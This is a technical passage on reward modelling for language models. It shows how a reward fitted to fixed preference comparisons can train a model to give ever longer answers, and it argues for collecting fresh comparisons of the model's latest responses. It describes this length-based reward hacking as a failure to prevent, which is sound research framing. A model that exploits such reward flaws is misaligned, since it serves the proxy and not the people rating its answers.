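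Context effects can cause a similar failure. For casual questions in the earlier example, a context-free reward of 0.6L − 0.1L², where L is the length in hundreds of words, fits every pair as well as the linear context logit does. This reward is highest at 300 words. The context logit's weight on length is 0.2 when the responses on offer average 200 words, so a developer who trains against that weight will reward ever longer answers. If the developer instead keeps collecting comparisons between the language model's latest answers, the weight falls as the answers get longer and reaches zero when they average 300 words. The two models then agree on the best length.

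A theorem by Song and colleagues, described by Raheja and Pochhi, also gives a more general reason to collect fresh comparisons. Under the theorem, methods such as DPO, when trained on a fixed dataset, need data that cover the responses of every possible policy, while reinforcement learning that samples new responses needs data that cover only those of the best policy. A developer can look for gaps by computing the last-layer features of the language model's newest responses, adding their differences to the design matrix and checking whether the rank rises. If it does, raters need to compare some of those responses before the developer can rely on their rewards.
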